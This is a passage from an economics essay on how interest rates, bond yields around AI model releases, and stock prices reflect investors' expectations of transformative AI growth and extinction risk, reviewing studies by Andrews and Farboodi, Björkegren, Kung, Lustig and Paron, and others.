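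The two models reach different results mainly because they make different assumptions about who buys bonds. In the 2025 model, every bondholder could instead buy capital, which comes with a share of the AI economy, so bonds have to compete with it. In the 2026 model, the people who set bond prices don't share in the gains from AI, and bonds protect them against becoming poorer.

Real bond markets contain both kinds of buyer. A pension fund that owns stocks and bonds can sell bonds to buy AI stocks, much as investors in the *Hedging the Singularity* model buy them for protection. A family with only a savings account can't easily do this, but it also has less effect on the market because it has less money. The 2026 model therefore seems most relevant if large bond buyers can't or won't switch to stocks.

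### Wealthy savers

Rich people tend to save a larger share of their income, so if AI makes the rich richer, total saving could rise and interest rates could fall. Some economists think growing wealth among the rich has already had this effect without AI. Harvard Magazine's *The Saving Glut of the Rich* (2022) describes research by Ludwig Straub, Atif Mian and Amir Sufi on why rates stayed low even as baby boomers entered retirement and began spending their savings.

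Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, applies the idea to AI. An earlier version of the paper sets out the mechanism:

1. AI does work that people used to do. Adding machines normally yields less and less because there are too few workers to use them, but AI capital supplies its own labor, so returns fall more slowly.
2. Most of the gains go to people who own capital, and they save a larger share as they get richer.
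3. Their saving lowers the return that new investments have to offer, which makes it easier to finance more AI.

Caballero finds that this feedback can give the economy more than one steady state. In the current version, a burst of optimism about AI can move the economy from a low-capital state to a high-capital one. If the optimism fades too soon, the economy returns to the low-capital state. If it lasts long enough, the data centers and other capital remain after stock prices fall, wages are higher than before, and the real interest rate is lower.

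But the real rate rises first. During the building boom, companies want to invest more than savers would otherwise provide, so the rate has to rise to get capital owners to put off consumption. Andrews and Farboodi present Caballero's argument as a savings glut that raises demand for safe assets and lowers Treasury yields, but in Caballero's account the lower rate comes at the end.

The United States in 2026 looks more like the building boom. In Axios' *Big Tech's borrowing binge gives Treasury bonds competition* (2026), Yulia Alekseeva of MissionSquare Investments says corporate bonds are competing directly with long-dated Treasuries and adding upward pressure on yields. Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook has described a similar sequence. According to MishTalk, she thinks investment may be keeping the neutral rate above its pre-pandemic level, and that the rate could fall later if AI gives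 well-off consumers a larger share of income.

Good news about AI could also lower rates if companies put off investing. A business that expects much better equipment in two years may wait rather than be stuck with today's, which would reduce demand for loans in the meantime. Andrews and Farboodi mention this possibility, but it is hard to reconcile with current spending on data centers.

Rachel (2025) estimates that the natural rate is between 0% and 1.2% and expects it to decline gently if nothing else changes. AI is one of the forces that could raise it instead, but Rachel thinks several of them would probably have to act together to return it to its pre-2008 level. If he is right, an optimistic view of AI could be consistent with fairly low rates, because other forces are still holding them down.

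Saving by the rich also makes interest rates a less reliable guide to what investors believe, because that saving depends on how much wealth people have and who owns it. If AI stocks rise sharply because investors expect large profits over the next few years, the owners' extra saving could hold down bond yields even if nobody expects explosive growth.

### Faster growth and safer government debt

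Investors in US government debt may worry that the government will let inflation erode its value, or will have to offer ever higher returns to sell more of it. If AI improves the public finances, these worries should ease and yields should fall. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) argue that people who buy Treasuries are therefore betting on AI, whether they realize it or not.

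Their argument starts from estimates by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes budget projections for Congress. If productivity growth is 0.1 percentage points a year lower over the next decade, revenue falls by $572 billion, but mandatory spending falls by only $43 billion. The costs of Medicare and Medicaid depend mostly on how many people turn 65, and after a person retires, their Social Security payments rise with prices rather than wages. Faster growth would therefore raise revenue a lot and spending only a little.

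Kung, Lustig and Paron calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual productivity growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of US government debt, about 4% of its $32.1 trillion market value. Their calculation lets interest rates rise with growth, as the standard theory predicts. If they hold rates fixed, the gain is $2.5 trillion, so the rise in rates cancels nearly half of it.

They are less clear about how far yields would fall, giving 70 basis points (0.70 percentage points) in one place and 101 in another. A 4% rise in bond prices implies a fall of about 70 basis points if the average wait for repayment is around six years, and about 100 if it is four (author's arithmetic). They also give two figures for how much revenue rises when GDP grows by 1%: 1.07% and 1.53%. *The silent wager* (Bales, 2026), a study for the German development bank KfW, cites 1.53 as their long-run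 estimate.

Even the lower yield figure may be too high. In his own simulation of the US debt, Bales assumes that yields fall by 30 basis points for each extra 0.1 percentage points of growth, which he considers an upper bound that is hard to reconcile with growth theory. Under that assumption, an extra 0.4 points of growth would leave the debt at 113% of GDP in 2056, compared with 139% if growth rose by the same amount but yields did not fall, and 185% without any productivity gains from AI.

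The improvement in the public finances could be much smaller. Congress might return the money through tax cuts, as it did in 2001 and 2003 after the surpluses of the late 1990s. AI could also move income from wages to profits. Researchers at the Yale Budget Lab warn that this could reduce revenue because the government generally taxes capital more lightly than labor (reported in Fortune, 2026). Economists at Brookings and the Federal Reserve estimate that AI could reduce US deficits by $2.2 trillion by 2036, but that the disruption it causes could cancel more than half of the savings (reported in Bove, 2026).

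Andrews and Farboodi looked for signs of this mechanism in the price of insurance against a US default. If news about AI makes the debt safer, the insurance should get cheaper, but they found no strong pattern around model releases. That counts against the simplest version of the argument. It doesn't rule out the version that Kung, Lustig and Paron give, because they attribute the 101 basis points to three other causes:

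- Lower expected inflation accounts for 39 basis points.
- A smaller term premium, which is the extra yield investors want for tying up their money for longer, accounts for 44.
- A larger convenience yield, which is the return investors give up to own something safe and easy to sell, accounts for 17.

Lower expected inflation would reduce the yield on ordinary Treasuries but not on TIPS, so this mechanism explains low nominal rates better than low real rates. Yields may also be a poor guide to how investors see the public finances. Lustig (2026) argues that when Treasury prices fall on bad fiscal news, the Federal Reserve is likely to buy a large share of the new debt, so yields reflect investors' views less clearly.

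The mechanism could mask the effect of a modest AI boom on yields more easily than that of an explosive one. Stronger public finances can remove only the premium that investors demand for doubts about the debt. Once that premium is gone, faster growth keeps raising yields, and stronger public finances can no longer offset the rise.

A risk of extinction would lower the value of government debt. In the calculation by Kung, Lustig and Paron, the government runs deficits worth $12.5 trillion over the next thirty years, and all of the debt's value comes from surpluses after 2055, which are worth $44.6 trillion today. A 10% chance that humanity dies out shortly before those surpluses begin would reduce their value by about $4.5 trillion, more than three times the gain from 0.1 percentage points of extra growth (author's arithmetic).

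### Disasters that people survive

AI could cause a disaster, such as a war over AI, that might leave most people alive but much poorer. Safe bonds would then be unusually valuable, because they would pay out when people badly needed the money. In a 2006 paper, Robert Barro argued that fear of rare disasters lowers the safe interest rate. Andrews and Farboodi distinguish such disasters from extinction, after which bonds would be worthless.

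The difference reverses the effect on rates. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of one of the following events (author's arithmetic):

- If the event is extinction, the real rate rises by about one percentage point.
- If the event permanently halves everyone's consumption but bonds still pay in full, the real rate falls by about one point with γ = 1, and by about three points with γ = 2.

Investors could therefore be very frightened of AI without the real rate changing. With γ = 1, a 1% yearly risk of extinction and a 1% yearly risk of the survivable disaster cancel out. With γ = 2, a 1% yearly risk of the survivable disaster would offset a 3% yearly risk of extinction, or about 60% over thirty years. If γ is closer to 0.5, as the evidence on growth and interest rates suggested, the same disaster risk lowers the rate by only 0.4 percentage points and would offset a much smaller risk of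 extinction.

This effect depends on bonds keeping their value in the disaster. A government that has lost half its tax base may default or print money. If bondholders recover only half the real value of what they are owed and γ = 1, the disaster no longer affects the interest rate.

The prices of contracts that pay out when the stock market crashes could help to distinguish fear of a survivable disaster from fear of extinction. Investors will pay more for these contracts if they expect to survive the disaster, but fear of extinction gives them no reason to.

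### New kinds of goods

Nicholas Decker, in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), objects that the standard argument treats growth only as more of the things people already buy, and leaves out things that nobody could buy before. If AI leads to much better products at the same prices, a dollar will buy more satisfaction in the future than it does today. People would then have a reason to save more. Someone who expects a treatment that slows aging to go on sale in twenty years, for instance, might well save for it. This extra saving could lower interest rates as transformative AI approached.

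A simple model shows how much novelty this requires. Suppose people spread their spending evenly over all the goods available, and the number of goods grows at a rate v. An extra dollar loses value only if people spend more on each good, so growth matters only to the extent that it exceeds v:

r = ρ + δ + γ(g − v)

With ρ = 1%, γ = 1 and no extinction risk, growth of 30% a year gives a real rate of 31% if there are no new goods. If the number of goods grows by 15% a year, the rate is 16%. If it grows by 30% a year, the rate is 1% despite the same growth (author's arithmetic).

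The best reply is that past growth brought new goods too. Television, antibiotics and computers arrived during ordinary growth, yet real rates tended to rise with expected growth. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's average estimate is that real rates rise 0.53 percentage points for each point of expected growth, which could mean that new goods have offset about half of the usual effect. For rates to stay flat, AI would have to bring more novelty per unit of growth than earlier technologies did, which is possible but which nobody has measured.

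Andrews and Farboodi mention two other ways that rates could stay flat or fall, both from an appendix to the work of Chow and colleagues. People might judge their consumption against what those around them consume, so an extra dollar would still matter a great deal to them after everyone had become richer. Or they might be short-sighted and not plan for growth they expect. Short-sightedness would affect interest rates in much the same way as ignorance of the arguments about AI.

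The objection about new goods doesn't affect the prediction for extinction, since δ stays in the formula. Someone who expects a wonderful future has a reason to save for it, but also a reason to spend now if they see a large risk of never reaching it.

### Whether people facing extinction would spend their savings

People who expect extinction have a reason to save less, because they enjoy what they spend today whether or not the world ends later, but benefit from their savings only if it survives. Some critics overlook this when they argue that savings won't matter if everyone dies, so it makes sense to plan for survival and save as usual.

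A more serious version of the objection is that people gain too little from changing their plans to bother. Take a household with $4 million to spend over forty years, with γ = 1, no impatience and a real interest rate of zero. It would normally spend $100,000 a year. Suppose it then learns that everyone may die in ten years' time (author's arithmetic):

- If the chance is 10%, the household does best to spend about $108,000 a year for ten years and $97,000 after that. The benefit is equivalent to having about $110 more to spend each year.
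- If the chance is 50%, it does best to spend $160,000 a year and then $80,000. The benefit is equivalent to about $5,600 more each year.

A household can easily ignore a benefit of $110 a year, and it might not be able to borrow at a rate that made spending more worthwhile. But if every household tried to spend 8% more, the economy couldn't produce the extra goods, and interest rates would have to rise until households stopped trying. A benefit that hardly matters to any one household can therefore noticeably affect interest rates, but only if people act on it.

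Professional traders can correct other kinds of mispricing when households don't react, but they would struggle to collect profits from a bet on extinction. Interest rates could therefore fail to reflect a 10% risk of extinction even if most people accepted it, though they should be more likely to reflect a 50% risk.

People might also spend the money on reducing the danger. This would affect interest rates in much the same way as spending it on a holiday, since money spent on safety research can't be lent. The objection is strongest for people who neither spend more nor try to prevent the disaster.

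### How to tell the mechanisms apart

Several of these mechanisms could operate at once, and a low real interest rate would not show which ones were at work. The table lists what each implies for bonds and stocks, along with an observation that would help identify it.

| Mechanism | Real yields on safe bonds | Stock prices | Observation that would help to identify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI gains go to people who don't buy bonds | Slightly lower | Unclear: profits grow, but investors demand a much higher return | Bond buyers expect their own incomes to fall while the economy grows |
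| Race to own AI | Much higher, even for one-year bonds | Higher, with investors accepting low returns | Saving and interest rates rise together |
| Wealthy owners save their gains | Higher during the building boom, lower afterwards | Higher during the boom | Saving by the rich rises with their AI wealth, and yields eventually fall on all safe bonds |
| Faster growth strengthens public finances | Lower for Treasuries | Higher if profits grow | Treasury yields fall relative to those of equally safe borrowers whose finances AI doesn't improve |
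| Disaster that people survive | Lower | Lower relative to bonds, except for companies that profit from the disaster | Insurance against a stock market crash becomes more expensive |
| New kinds of goods | Little changed or lower | Higher if the sellers earn large profits | People say they are saving for products that don't exist yet |
| People don't react to extinction risk | Unchanged | Unchanged | People who think extinction likely save as much as similar people who don't |

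## How bond yields move when AI models are released

Andrews and Farboodi found that US government bond yields fell around major AI model releases. The standard formula predicts a rise if a release makes investors expect faster growth or a greater risk of extinction. They used an event study, treating each release as news about AI. If yields tend to move one way when investors get such news, and don't move that way at other times, the news is probably responsible. Unlike inferring investors' expectations from the level of interest rates, this method doesn't require a guess at what rates would have been without AI.

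The study focuses on bonds rather than stocks because a bond's payments are fixed. News about AI can move a share price by changing expected profits, even if nobody changes their mind about growth or survival. The price of a Treasury bond depends mostly on how much investors value future money, and transformative AI should change how much they value it.

### Thirty releases

The July 2026 version of the study covers 30 dates, from OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 to December 2025. On each date, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI (Elon Musk's AI company) released a major update to its flagship model. Andrews and Farboodi chose these four companies because their models usually ranked near the top of Arena, a leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two AI answers. Each company had a model in the top five in at least 47% of the rankings in which it appeared, while no other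 organisation did in more than 6%.

The study measures the change in yields from 15 trading days before a release to 15 trading days after it, and again with 30 days on either side. The windows start before the release because some outsiders see new models before the public does.

Sixteen of the 30 dates fall in 2025, so many of the windows overlap. On 27 February 2025, for example, OpenAI released GPT-4.5 three trading days after Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and that day lies inside the 30-day windows of six different releases (author's count). Andrews and Farboodi deal with the overlap by assuming that the effects of releases add up:

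change in yield on a given day = Σ αⱼ + everything else

The sum runs over every release whose window includes that day, and j is the number of trading days since the release (negative if the release is still to come). For example, the change on 27 February includes α₃ for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and α₀ for GPT-4.5. A regression estimates all the α's together, and adding them up from the start of the window gives the total change in yield around a typical release. If some releases matter much more than others, the estimates mix their effects in ways that are hard to interpret. Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge this but think an imperfect correction is better than none.

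### Whether the fall could be chance

After AI model releases, long-term Treasury yields fell on a simple average by more than 10 basis points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. A 10-basis-point fall raises the price of a bond that makes a single payment in thirty years by about 3%.

Yields move for many reasons, so the average of 30 changes could be negative by chance. Suppose yields move up or down at random by about 6 basis points a day. The average change over 30 separate windows would typically differ from zero by about 6 basis points if each window lasted 30 days, and by 8.5 if each lasted 60 (author's arithmetic). Longer windows include more unrelated movement, and overlap increases the error further because the windows no longer provide 30 independent observations.

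Andrews and Farboodi use two tests to judge whether luck is a plausible explanation:

- The permutation test replaces the real release dates with random ones, keeping the same number in each year, and reruns the regression. After 5,000 repetitions, it shows how often random dates produce a change as extreme as the real one. It assumes that companies' release dates are as good as random within a year, which would be wrong if one company hurried out a model because a rival had just released one.
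- The time-shift test keeps the real dates, including any bunching, and slides the history of yields past them by up to 199 trading days in either direction. It assumes that changes in yields follow the same statistical pattern throughout. It also needs 199 days of data after the last release, which removes eight of the 30 dates.

Each test gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if releases had no effect. Among a dozen bond series, one could easily have a small p-value by chance, so Andrews and Farboodi also calculate p-values that correct for testing many series. With 15-day windows, the corrected p-values are 0.039 on the permutation test and 0.080 on the time-shift test. With 30-day windows, they are 0.132 and 0.150.

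The evidence is therefore fairly good for the shorter window and weak for the longer one. Getting a single result from each test means doubling its smaller p-value, to allow for having tried two windows. The doubled values are 0.078 and 0.16, and neither meets the usual 5% standard.

### Releases that brought AI forecasts forward

A release can also disappoint, so Andrews and Farboodi use a Metaculus question about when the first general AI system will appear to separate good news about AI progress from bad. To count, a single system has to pass a demanding Turing test, have general robotic abilities and do well on a set of knowledge tests. They measure how the median forecast changed from 15 trading days before each release to 15 after. The forecast date moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13.

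Yields fell significantly only around the 17 releases that came with earlier forecasts. The table gives the corrected p-values.

| Test and window | Forecast moved earlier (17 releases) | Forecast moved later (13 releases) |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation, 15 days | 0.007 | 0.976 |
| Permutation, 30 days | 0.040 | 0.744 |
| Time-shift, 15 days | 0.030 | 1.000 |
| Time-shift, 30 days | 0.120 | 1.000 |

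Yields on high-quality corporate bonds followed the same pattern, so whatever happened was not confined to government debt.

A significant result in one group and an insignificant one in the other do not prove that the groups differ. A more direct check ranks the releases by how far the forecast moved and by how far yields moved, then compares the two orders. A correlation of 1 would mean identical orders, and 0 would mean no relation. In the 15-day window, the correlation is 0.61 for ten-year TIPS and 0.50 for ten-year Treasuries, so the more the forecast date moved closer, the more yields tended to fall. The corrected p-value is 0.003. In the 30-day window, the correlations are much smaller, and the corrected p-value is 0.441.

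Even the 15-day result is probably less certain than it looks, because 12 of the 30 release dates fall within a week of another one. For example, Google released Gemini 3 Pro the day after xAI released Grok 4.1, so both releases have nearly the same change in yields and in the forecast, yet they count as two separate pieces of evidence in the test.

It is also odd that yields didn't rise when progress seemed to slow. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that these releases weren't really bad news. On another Metaculus question, about whether human-level AI will exist before 2040, the probability rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around the 13 "slower" releases and 1.3 points around the 17 "faster" ones. This may explain why yields didn't rise around some of the early releases, but it can't explain much after autumn 2023, because by then forecasters already put the probability above 95%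 and had little room to raise it.

### Comparing Treasuries with TIPS

Yields would fall if each release made investors think an extreme outcome was less likely. Andrews and Farboodi found a way to test whether this could be the whole explanation. Every bond is worthless after an extreme outcome, so a change in the probability of that outcome should change the prices of two bonds that pay on the same date by the same proportion.

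Take an ordinary Treasury and a TIPS bond, each making a single payment in twenty years. If the chance of an extreme outcome before then falls from 10% to 5%, and nothing else changes, both prices rise by a factor of 0.95/0.90, or about 5.6% (author's arithmetic). The ratio of the two prices stays the same. That ratio is

Treasury price ÷ TIPS price = ((1 + Treasury yield) ÷ (1 + TIPS yield))^(−h)

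where h is the number of years until payment. If it moves, investors must have changed their minds about something in the futures where money still matters, such as inflation.

The price of ordinary Treasuries relative to TIPS hardly changed at short maturities. For bonds of nine years or more it rose by a marginally significant amount, and the evidence for a rise grew stronger with maturity. This suggests that investors came to expect lower inflation in the long run. Lower expected inflation can't fully explain the fall in Treasury yields, however, because TIPS yields also fell.

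Andrews and Farboodi say they strongly reject the idea that changed odds of extreme outcomes explain the whole fall in yields. That seems too confident. The ratio test pools all 30 releases, and the inflation rate implied by ordinary Treasuries and TIPS fell at every maturity around the 13 "slower" ones. Around the 17 "faster" releases, where yields fell most, the implied rate fell only at longer maturities, and the fall was marginally significant only at the longest. TIPS are also harder to trade than ordinary Treasuries, so changes in trading conditions can move the ratio. Even a clear rejection would not rule out that changed odds caused part of the fall in yields.

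### How much beliefs would have to change

Andrews and Farboodi also estimate how far investors' beliefs would have had to move. They use TIPS yields to work out the rates at which investors can lock in lending that starts ten years from now, and compare the average change around releases with the average change across all dates. These distant rates fell by about 0.098 percentage points more around releases. In their model,

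γ × (change in expected growth) + (change in yearly chance of an extreme outcome) ≈ −0.098 points

With γ = 2, the average release would have lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year if nothing else had changed. If only the yearly probability of the extreme outcome had changed, it would have fallen by 0.098 percentage points. Any combination of the two changes that satisfies the equation would also fit. Uncertainty about growth seems to have contributed little to the fall in rates, because it should affect more distant rates more strongly, and the fall was about the same at horizons from 11 to 20 years.

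The model relies on some strong assumptions. It assumes that people can insure one another against every risk, so a single representative investor can stand in for everyone. It also assumes that after the first ten years, the extreme outcome has the same probability each year, and that this probability is unrelated to how much growth AI brings. Andrews and Farboodi doubt this last assumption, since more powerful AI would plausibly affect both the probability and growth. They also assume that influences on yields other than AI have the same average effect around releases as at other times.

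The estimates look less plausible when added up. Over 30 releases, expected annual growth would have dropped by a total of 1.47 percentage points, which is most of the 2% that people usually expect. With γ = 0.5, which is closer to the evidence from past interest rates, the drop would be almost 6 points. If the extreme outcome alone explained the fall in yields, its yearly probability would have dropped by 2.93 points. Investors must then have started with a yearly probability at least that high, which amounts to about 45% over twenty years, unless they raised it again between releases (author's arithmetic). It is hard to believe that investors were that worried or hopeful at the end of 2022, when the ten-year real rate was only 1.6%.

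Real yields also rose overall after 2022, so something must have pushed them up between releases by more than the releases pulled them down. Some of that push may have come from other AI news, such as announcements of new data centers. The study measures only the effect of model releases, so the total effect of AI on yields could have the opposite sign.

### How the study changed between versions

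*Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi 2025), the first version of the study, covered only 2023 and 2024. It included a fifth company, China's DeepSeek, and took simple averages without correcting for overlap. Yields fell by about 12 basis points. This implied larger changes in belief than in the later version, with a drop of 0.21 percentage points in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, or of about 0.1 percentage points in expected growth with γ = 2.

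Andrews and Farboodi's conclusion was also more pessimistic. They thought recent releases might have made investors gloomier about AI's effect on growth. In the abstract of the September 2025 version, the first with the present title, they still interpreted the falls in yields as a sign that investors had lowered their growth expectations, saw extreme outcomes as less likely, or both. In an opinion piece that October, they wrote that bond investors seemed unconvinced that AI would bring sustained or widespread growth (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025).

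By July 2026, Andrews and Farboodi no longer took a position on the direction. Other economists had proposed ways that good news about AI could lower yields, and Andrews and Farboodi now say they can't tell from their data which explanation is right. They conclude only that investors take seriously the possibility of broad effects on the economy.

The sample also changed in several ways. The first version left out 2025 because of tariff announcements and other policy changes, but more than half of the dates now come from that year. DeepSeek is no longer in the main sample. Some models also have new dates. Grok 1.5 moved from 28 March to 15 May 2024, and Gemini 2.0 moved from December 2024 to the release of its Flash model in January 2025. These choices are all defensible, and yields fell in every version. But researchers with this much freedom can get a small p-value without meaning to, and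 the formal tests don't account for that.

### Open-weight models

Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, also found the cumulative size of the effect puzzling. By his calculation, the original estimates implied that releases in 2023 and 2024 had left long-term Treasury yields 1.5 percentage points lower than they would otherwise have been, when yields averaged around 4.25%.

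Almost all the models behind those estimates were closed, meaning the company keeps them on its own computers and sells access. Björkegren added open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. His sample has 47 releases up to August 2025, 24 closed and 23 open. The open ones come from Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral, with a few from Google and OpenAI.

In the 15-day windows, long-term yields fell by a median of about 10 basis points around closed releases and rose by a median of about 10 around open ones. When Björkegren pooled the two kinds of release, the effect was close to zero. His regression, which corrects for overlap and for the general trend in yields, gives somewhat larger changes. The table shows them in basis points, with p-values in brackets.

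| Treasury maturity | Closed models | Open-weight models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | −9.8 (0.07) | −4.5 (0.50) | 5.3 (0.53) |
| 5 years | −19.8 (below 0.01) | +11.6 (0.13) | 31.4 (below 0.01) |
| 10 years | −19.5 (below 0.01) | +12.8 (0.07) | 32.3 (below 0.01) |
| 30 years | −17.6 (0.01) | +12.8 (0.06) | 30.4 (below 0.01) |

The evidence is much stronger for the difference between the two kinds of release than for the rise around open models. The rise is harder to distinguish from chance when Björkegren uses medians or controls for other news. He also found that his 95% confidence intervals for ten- and thirty-year yields contain the true value only about 91% or 92% of the time, so the p-values are slightly too small. The difference shrinks to 15 to 18 basis points for thirty-year TIPS, so changes in expected inflation probably account for part of it.

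It is not obvious why a license should matter so much to bond investors. Björkegren suggests that open models allow more companies to invest in AI, which would increase borrowing, or that investors expect open models to bring more growth or more existential risk. Some critics consider open models especially dangerous because users can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. But if fear of extinction explained the pattern, yields should not fall when companies release closed models, which are usually the most capable.

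The pattern could also be a coincidence of timing. Meta released Llama 3.3 a day after OpenAI's o1, and OpenAI released its own open-weight model two days before GPT-5. Yield changes around both releases in each pair cover almost the same few weeks, so we can learn very little from them about the difference between open and closed models. The estimate has to come from the smaller number of releases that are further apart.

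### Why the two studies disagree about forecasts

Björkegren also sorted the model releases he studied by whether the Metaculus forecast for general AI moved earlier or later, and found no meaningful difference in yields. Andrews and Farboodi used the same forecast and a similar method, but they did find a difference, and it is one of their main results.

The most likely reason for the different results is that Björkegren's comparison mixes open and closed models. The forecast shifts in similar ways around both. If faster progress lowers yields when the model is closed but raises them or has no effect when it is open, combining the two groups will hide part of the fall. When Björkegren looked at closed models alone, thirty-year yields fell more around releases that brought the forecast forward, as they do in the other study. For open models, yields rose very slightly more around such releases.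 He warns that both estimates are extremely imprecise, so they offer a possible explanation for the papers' different results but don't confirm it.

Andrews and Farboodi ran a similar test by adding 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek, whose flagship models were open-weight during this period. Yields still fell around the releases that brought the forecast forward, but the evidence was weaker. About a third of the releases in this larger sample are open, compared with about half in Björkegren's, so one would expect less cancellation, though still some.

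The main sample in the July 2026 study also includes five release dates from after Björkegren's sample ends, and the two papers date some models differently. Each group has so few releases that moving a handful could change which results are significant. The link with forecasts is therefore best treated as a finding about closed models that still needs to be confirmed with new releases.

### Other reasons yields might have fallen

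The tests assume that model releases don't tend to coincide with other events that move bond prices. The most obvious threat to this assumption is the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank on 10 March 2023, which sent investors rushing into Treasuries four days before OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released the first Claude. Andrews and Farboodi find similar results when they drop that release date or any other. When they drop two or three dates, the direction stays the same, but some combinations make the result statistically insignificant.

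The fall in long-term yields around the 17 "faster" releases remains significant after controlling for surprises in economic data, stock market volatility and the tone of the news. It is also unusual compared with yield changes around random dates drawn from Federal Reserve meetings, inflation reports, job reports, Treasury auctions and other scheduled events. These checks make it unlikely that any one familiar kind of news explains the result, but they can't rule out a chance combination of several.

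A more serious problem is that yields start to fall 10 to 15 trading days before a release. In Björkegren's estimates for closed models, the thirty-year yield has dropped 12.2 of its eventual 17.6 basis points by the day before. A few testers with early access seem unlikely to move the market for US government debt two or three weeks ahead, especially as they would have to guess how other investors would later react. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, received a version of GPT-4.5 a week before the public, though rumors about GPT-5 circulated for months. A cause unrelated to the model could just as easily explain the early fall.

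Shorter windows would leave less room for other causes. Stock researchers can often use them. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), for example, looks only from a day before a release to five days after. Andrews and Farboodi found in 2025 that the fall in twenty- and thirty-year Treasury yields was still barely statistically significant with windows of five days on either side, before any correction for testing several bonds. Björkegren's gap between open and closed models also remains with shorter windows, but it is smaller. Christensen and Rudebusch used three-day windows for the natural rate and also found a fall, though it totalled at most 0.35 percentage points. By comparison, thirty falls of 10 basis points would add up to 3 percentage points. The two studies measure different things, but the comparison suggests that most of the movement happens outside the few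 days when a release is the main AI news.

The first version of the study also tested whether yields moved by unusually large amounts in either direction around releases. They didn't, which surprised Andrews and Farboodi. This is evidence against the idea that investors drastically revise their view of the world with each release, sometimes up and sometimes down. It doesn't rule out a small, consistent fall in yields. If yields normally change by about 26 basis points over a 30-day window, an extra fall of 10 points at each release would raise the average size of the change to only about 27.5 (author's arithmetic), which is too small an increase to detect with 16 dates.

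Data from more releases would improve the evidence most. Companies now release major models so often that a test using only 2026 data, with the dates, windows and sorting rule fixed in advance, could soon include as many events as the first version did.

### What the response reveals about investors' knowledge

If AI releases do cause yields to fall, then some government bond traders pay attention to AI and think it matters outside the technology sector. That wouldn't show that they have come across the arguments that AI could cause an intelligence explosion or human extinction. An investor may buy bonds after a release because she expects AI to reduce inflation or put people out of work, and she can reach either conclusion by reading about what the new model does.

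Andrews and Farboodi describe their result as a sign that investors take transformative AI seriously, but "transformative AI" covers a wide range of effects. An ordinary technology could also change expected growth by 0.049 points, and a bond's price doesn't show whether the buyer had anything more dramatic in mind.

An event study also measures how much investors' beliefs change, not how strong they are. An investor who has never thought about superintelligence has no reason to trade when a new model comes out. Neither does one who has studied it for years and puts the chance of extinction at 20%, if the model is about as good as they expected. A weak response is therefore consistent both with investors knowing nothing about superintelligence and with their having already expected the model's abilities.

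The direction of the response is slightly more informative. Under the standard formula, yields should have risen if each release had led more investors to accept the specialists' case. Yields fell around the releases of closed models, so either few investors were persuaded, or persuading them lowered yields through one of the mechanisms that can do so. Yields could also have fallen because investors who already feared extinction found the releases reassuring. Those investors must already have known at least some of the arguments, but the comparison with TIPS suggests that they can't account for the whole fall.

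Model releases are a poor test of whether investors know the arguments because they mainly show what AI can do. A better test would use dates when the arguments themselves reached a wide audience, such as the publication of Amodei's essay in September 2026 or of the paper by Chan and colleagues later that month. If long-term real yields consistently rose on such dates, when no new model had appeared, that would suggest that some investors were hearing the arguments for the first time and finding them convincing.

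## What stock prices say about expected AI gains and losses

Shareholders receive whatever a company can spare, rather than the fixed payments that bondholders get. One can use share prices to infer what investors expect from AI only if one knows which companies will profit from it and for how long.

### Why a boom can leave share prices flat

Suppose a share will pay $1 next year, its payouts will grow at a rate g every year after that, and investors require a yearly return of r. The share is then worth

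price = $1 ÷ (r − g)

With r = 6% and g = 2%, the price is $25. If AI then adds two percentage points to economic growth, the price could go in any direction (author's arithmetic):

- If the company's payouts grow two points faster and the required return also rises by two points, the price stays at $25.
- If the required return rises by only one point, which is close to what Chow and colleagues' average estimate implies, the price rises to about $33.
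- If competition passes all the gains to customers, so that payouts still grow by 2%, and the required return rises by two points, the price falls to about $17.

Halperin told Roytburg that stocks are "a giant pain in the butt" for measuring what investors expect from AI, which is why he prefers real interest rates. He thinks competition between OpenAI and Anthropic could leave AI developers like Uber and Lyft, which make money but are less profitable than Google or Apple. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that might gain most, were still private when he spoke in September 2026, so they had no public stock price that directly measured their value.

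In the same example, an extinction risk of 1% a year would reduce the price from $25 to $20, but so would a slightly higher required return or slightly slower growth.

### An early attempt to read AI share prices

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimate a 0.4% chance of transformative artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2043. They define this as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They base their estimate mostly on technical and political reasons, but they also try to use asset prices. In an appendix, they describe what prices should look like if investors expected transformative AGI.

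| What investors expect | Interest rates | Asset prices |
|---|---|---|
| No transformative AGI | Low | Normal |
| Transformative AGI | High | Low for companies AGI can replace, high for AGI companies and their suppliers |
| Deadly AGI | High | Low for productive assets, high for things people can enjoy now |

In May 2023 the first row seemed to fit best. The thirty-year real interest rate was 1.6%, and most large technology companies had ordinary valuations. The exception was Nvidia, which makes the chips used to train AI and traded at 173 times its yearly earnings. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders treated Nvidia's valuation as weak evidence that investors expected AGI, and Anthropic's value of about $4 billion as weak evidence that they didn't. If AGI produced $100 trillion a year, and Anthropic had a 10% chance of capturing a tenth of that for ten years, the company should have been worth $10 trillion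 before discounting.

They put little weight on public markets, which had poorly predicted the effects of computers, the internet and mobile phones. They trusted company insiders more, and noted that Alphabet, Google's parent, had $115 billion in cash but wasn't using it to hire many more AI researchers.

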